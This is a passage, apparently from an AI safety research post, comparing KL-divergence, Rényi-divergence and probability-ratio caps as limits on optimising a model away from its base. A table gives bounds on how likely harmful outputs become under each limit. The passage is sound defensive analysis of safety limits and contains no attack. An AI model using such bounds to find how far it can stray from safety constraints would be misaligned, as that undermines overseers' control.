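| Type of limit | Good answer has a base rate of 1% | Good answer has a base rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 14.7% | 33% |
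| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.49% | 5.0% |
| Cap on the ratio | 0.005% | 0.5% |

For the same gain in usefulness, the stricter limits are far safer than a KL budget if good answers are much more common than the harm under the base. Under a cap, the bound on harm stays below the good answer's probability by the same factor as in the base. If the good answer is as rare as the harm, a cap that lets the good answer become likely also allows the harm to become as likely, as a KL budget does.

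*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimisation for a related reason. Such limits restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, so the loss of performance would be too high for the safety gained. This objection is reasonable where a system is valuable because it finds solutions the base almost never finds, but it is weaker where the base often produces a good answer and selection only has to pick it out.

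A cap is also harder to verify than an average, because a single unsampled output with a huge ratio violates it. Best-of-n guarantees a cap, but it needs n draws for every answer. To avoid the extra draws, several groups cited by Beirami and colleagues train a new model to imitate best-of-n's answers, but this training doesn't guarantee that the new model keeps every ratio below n.
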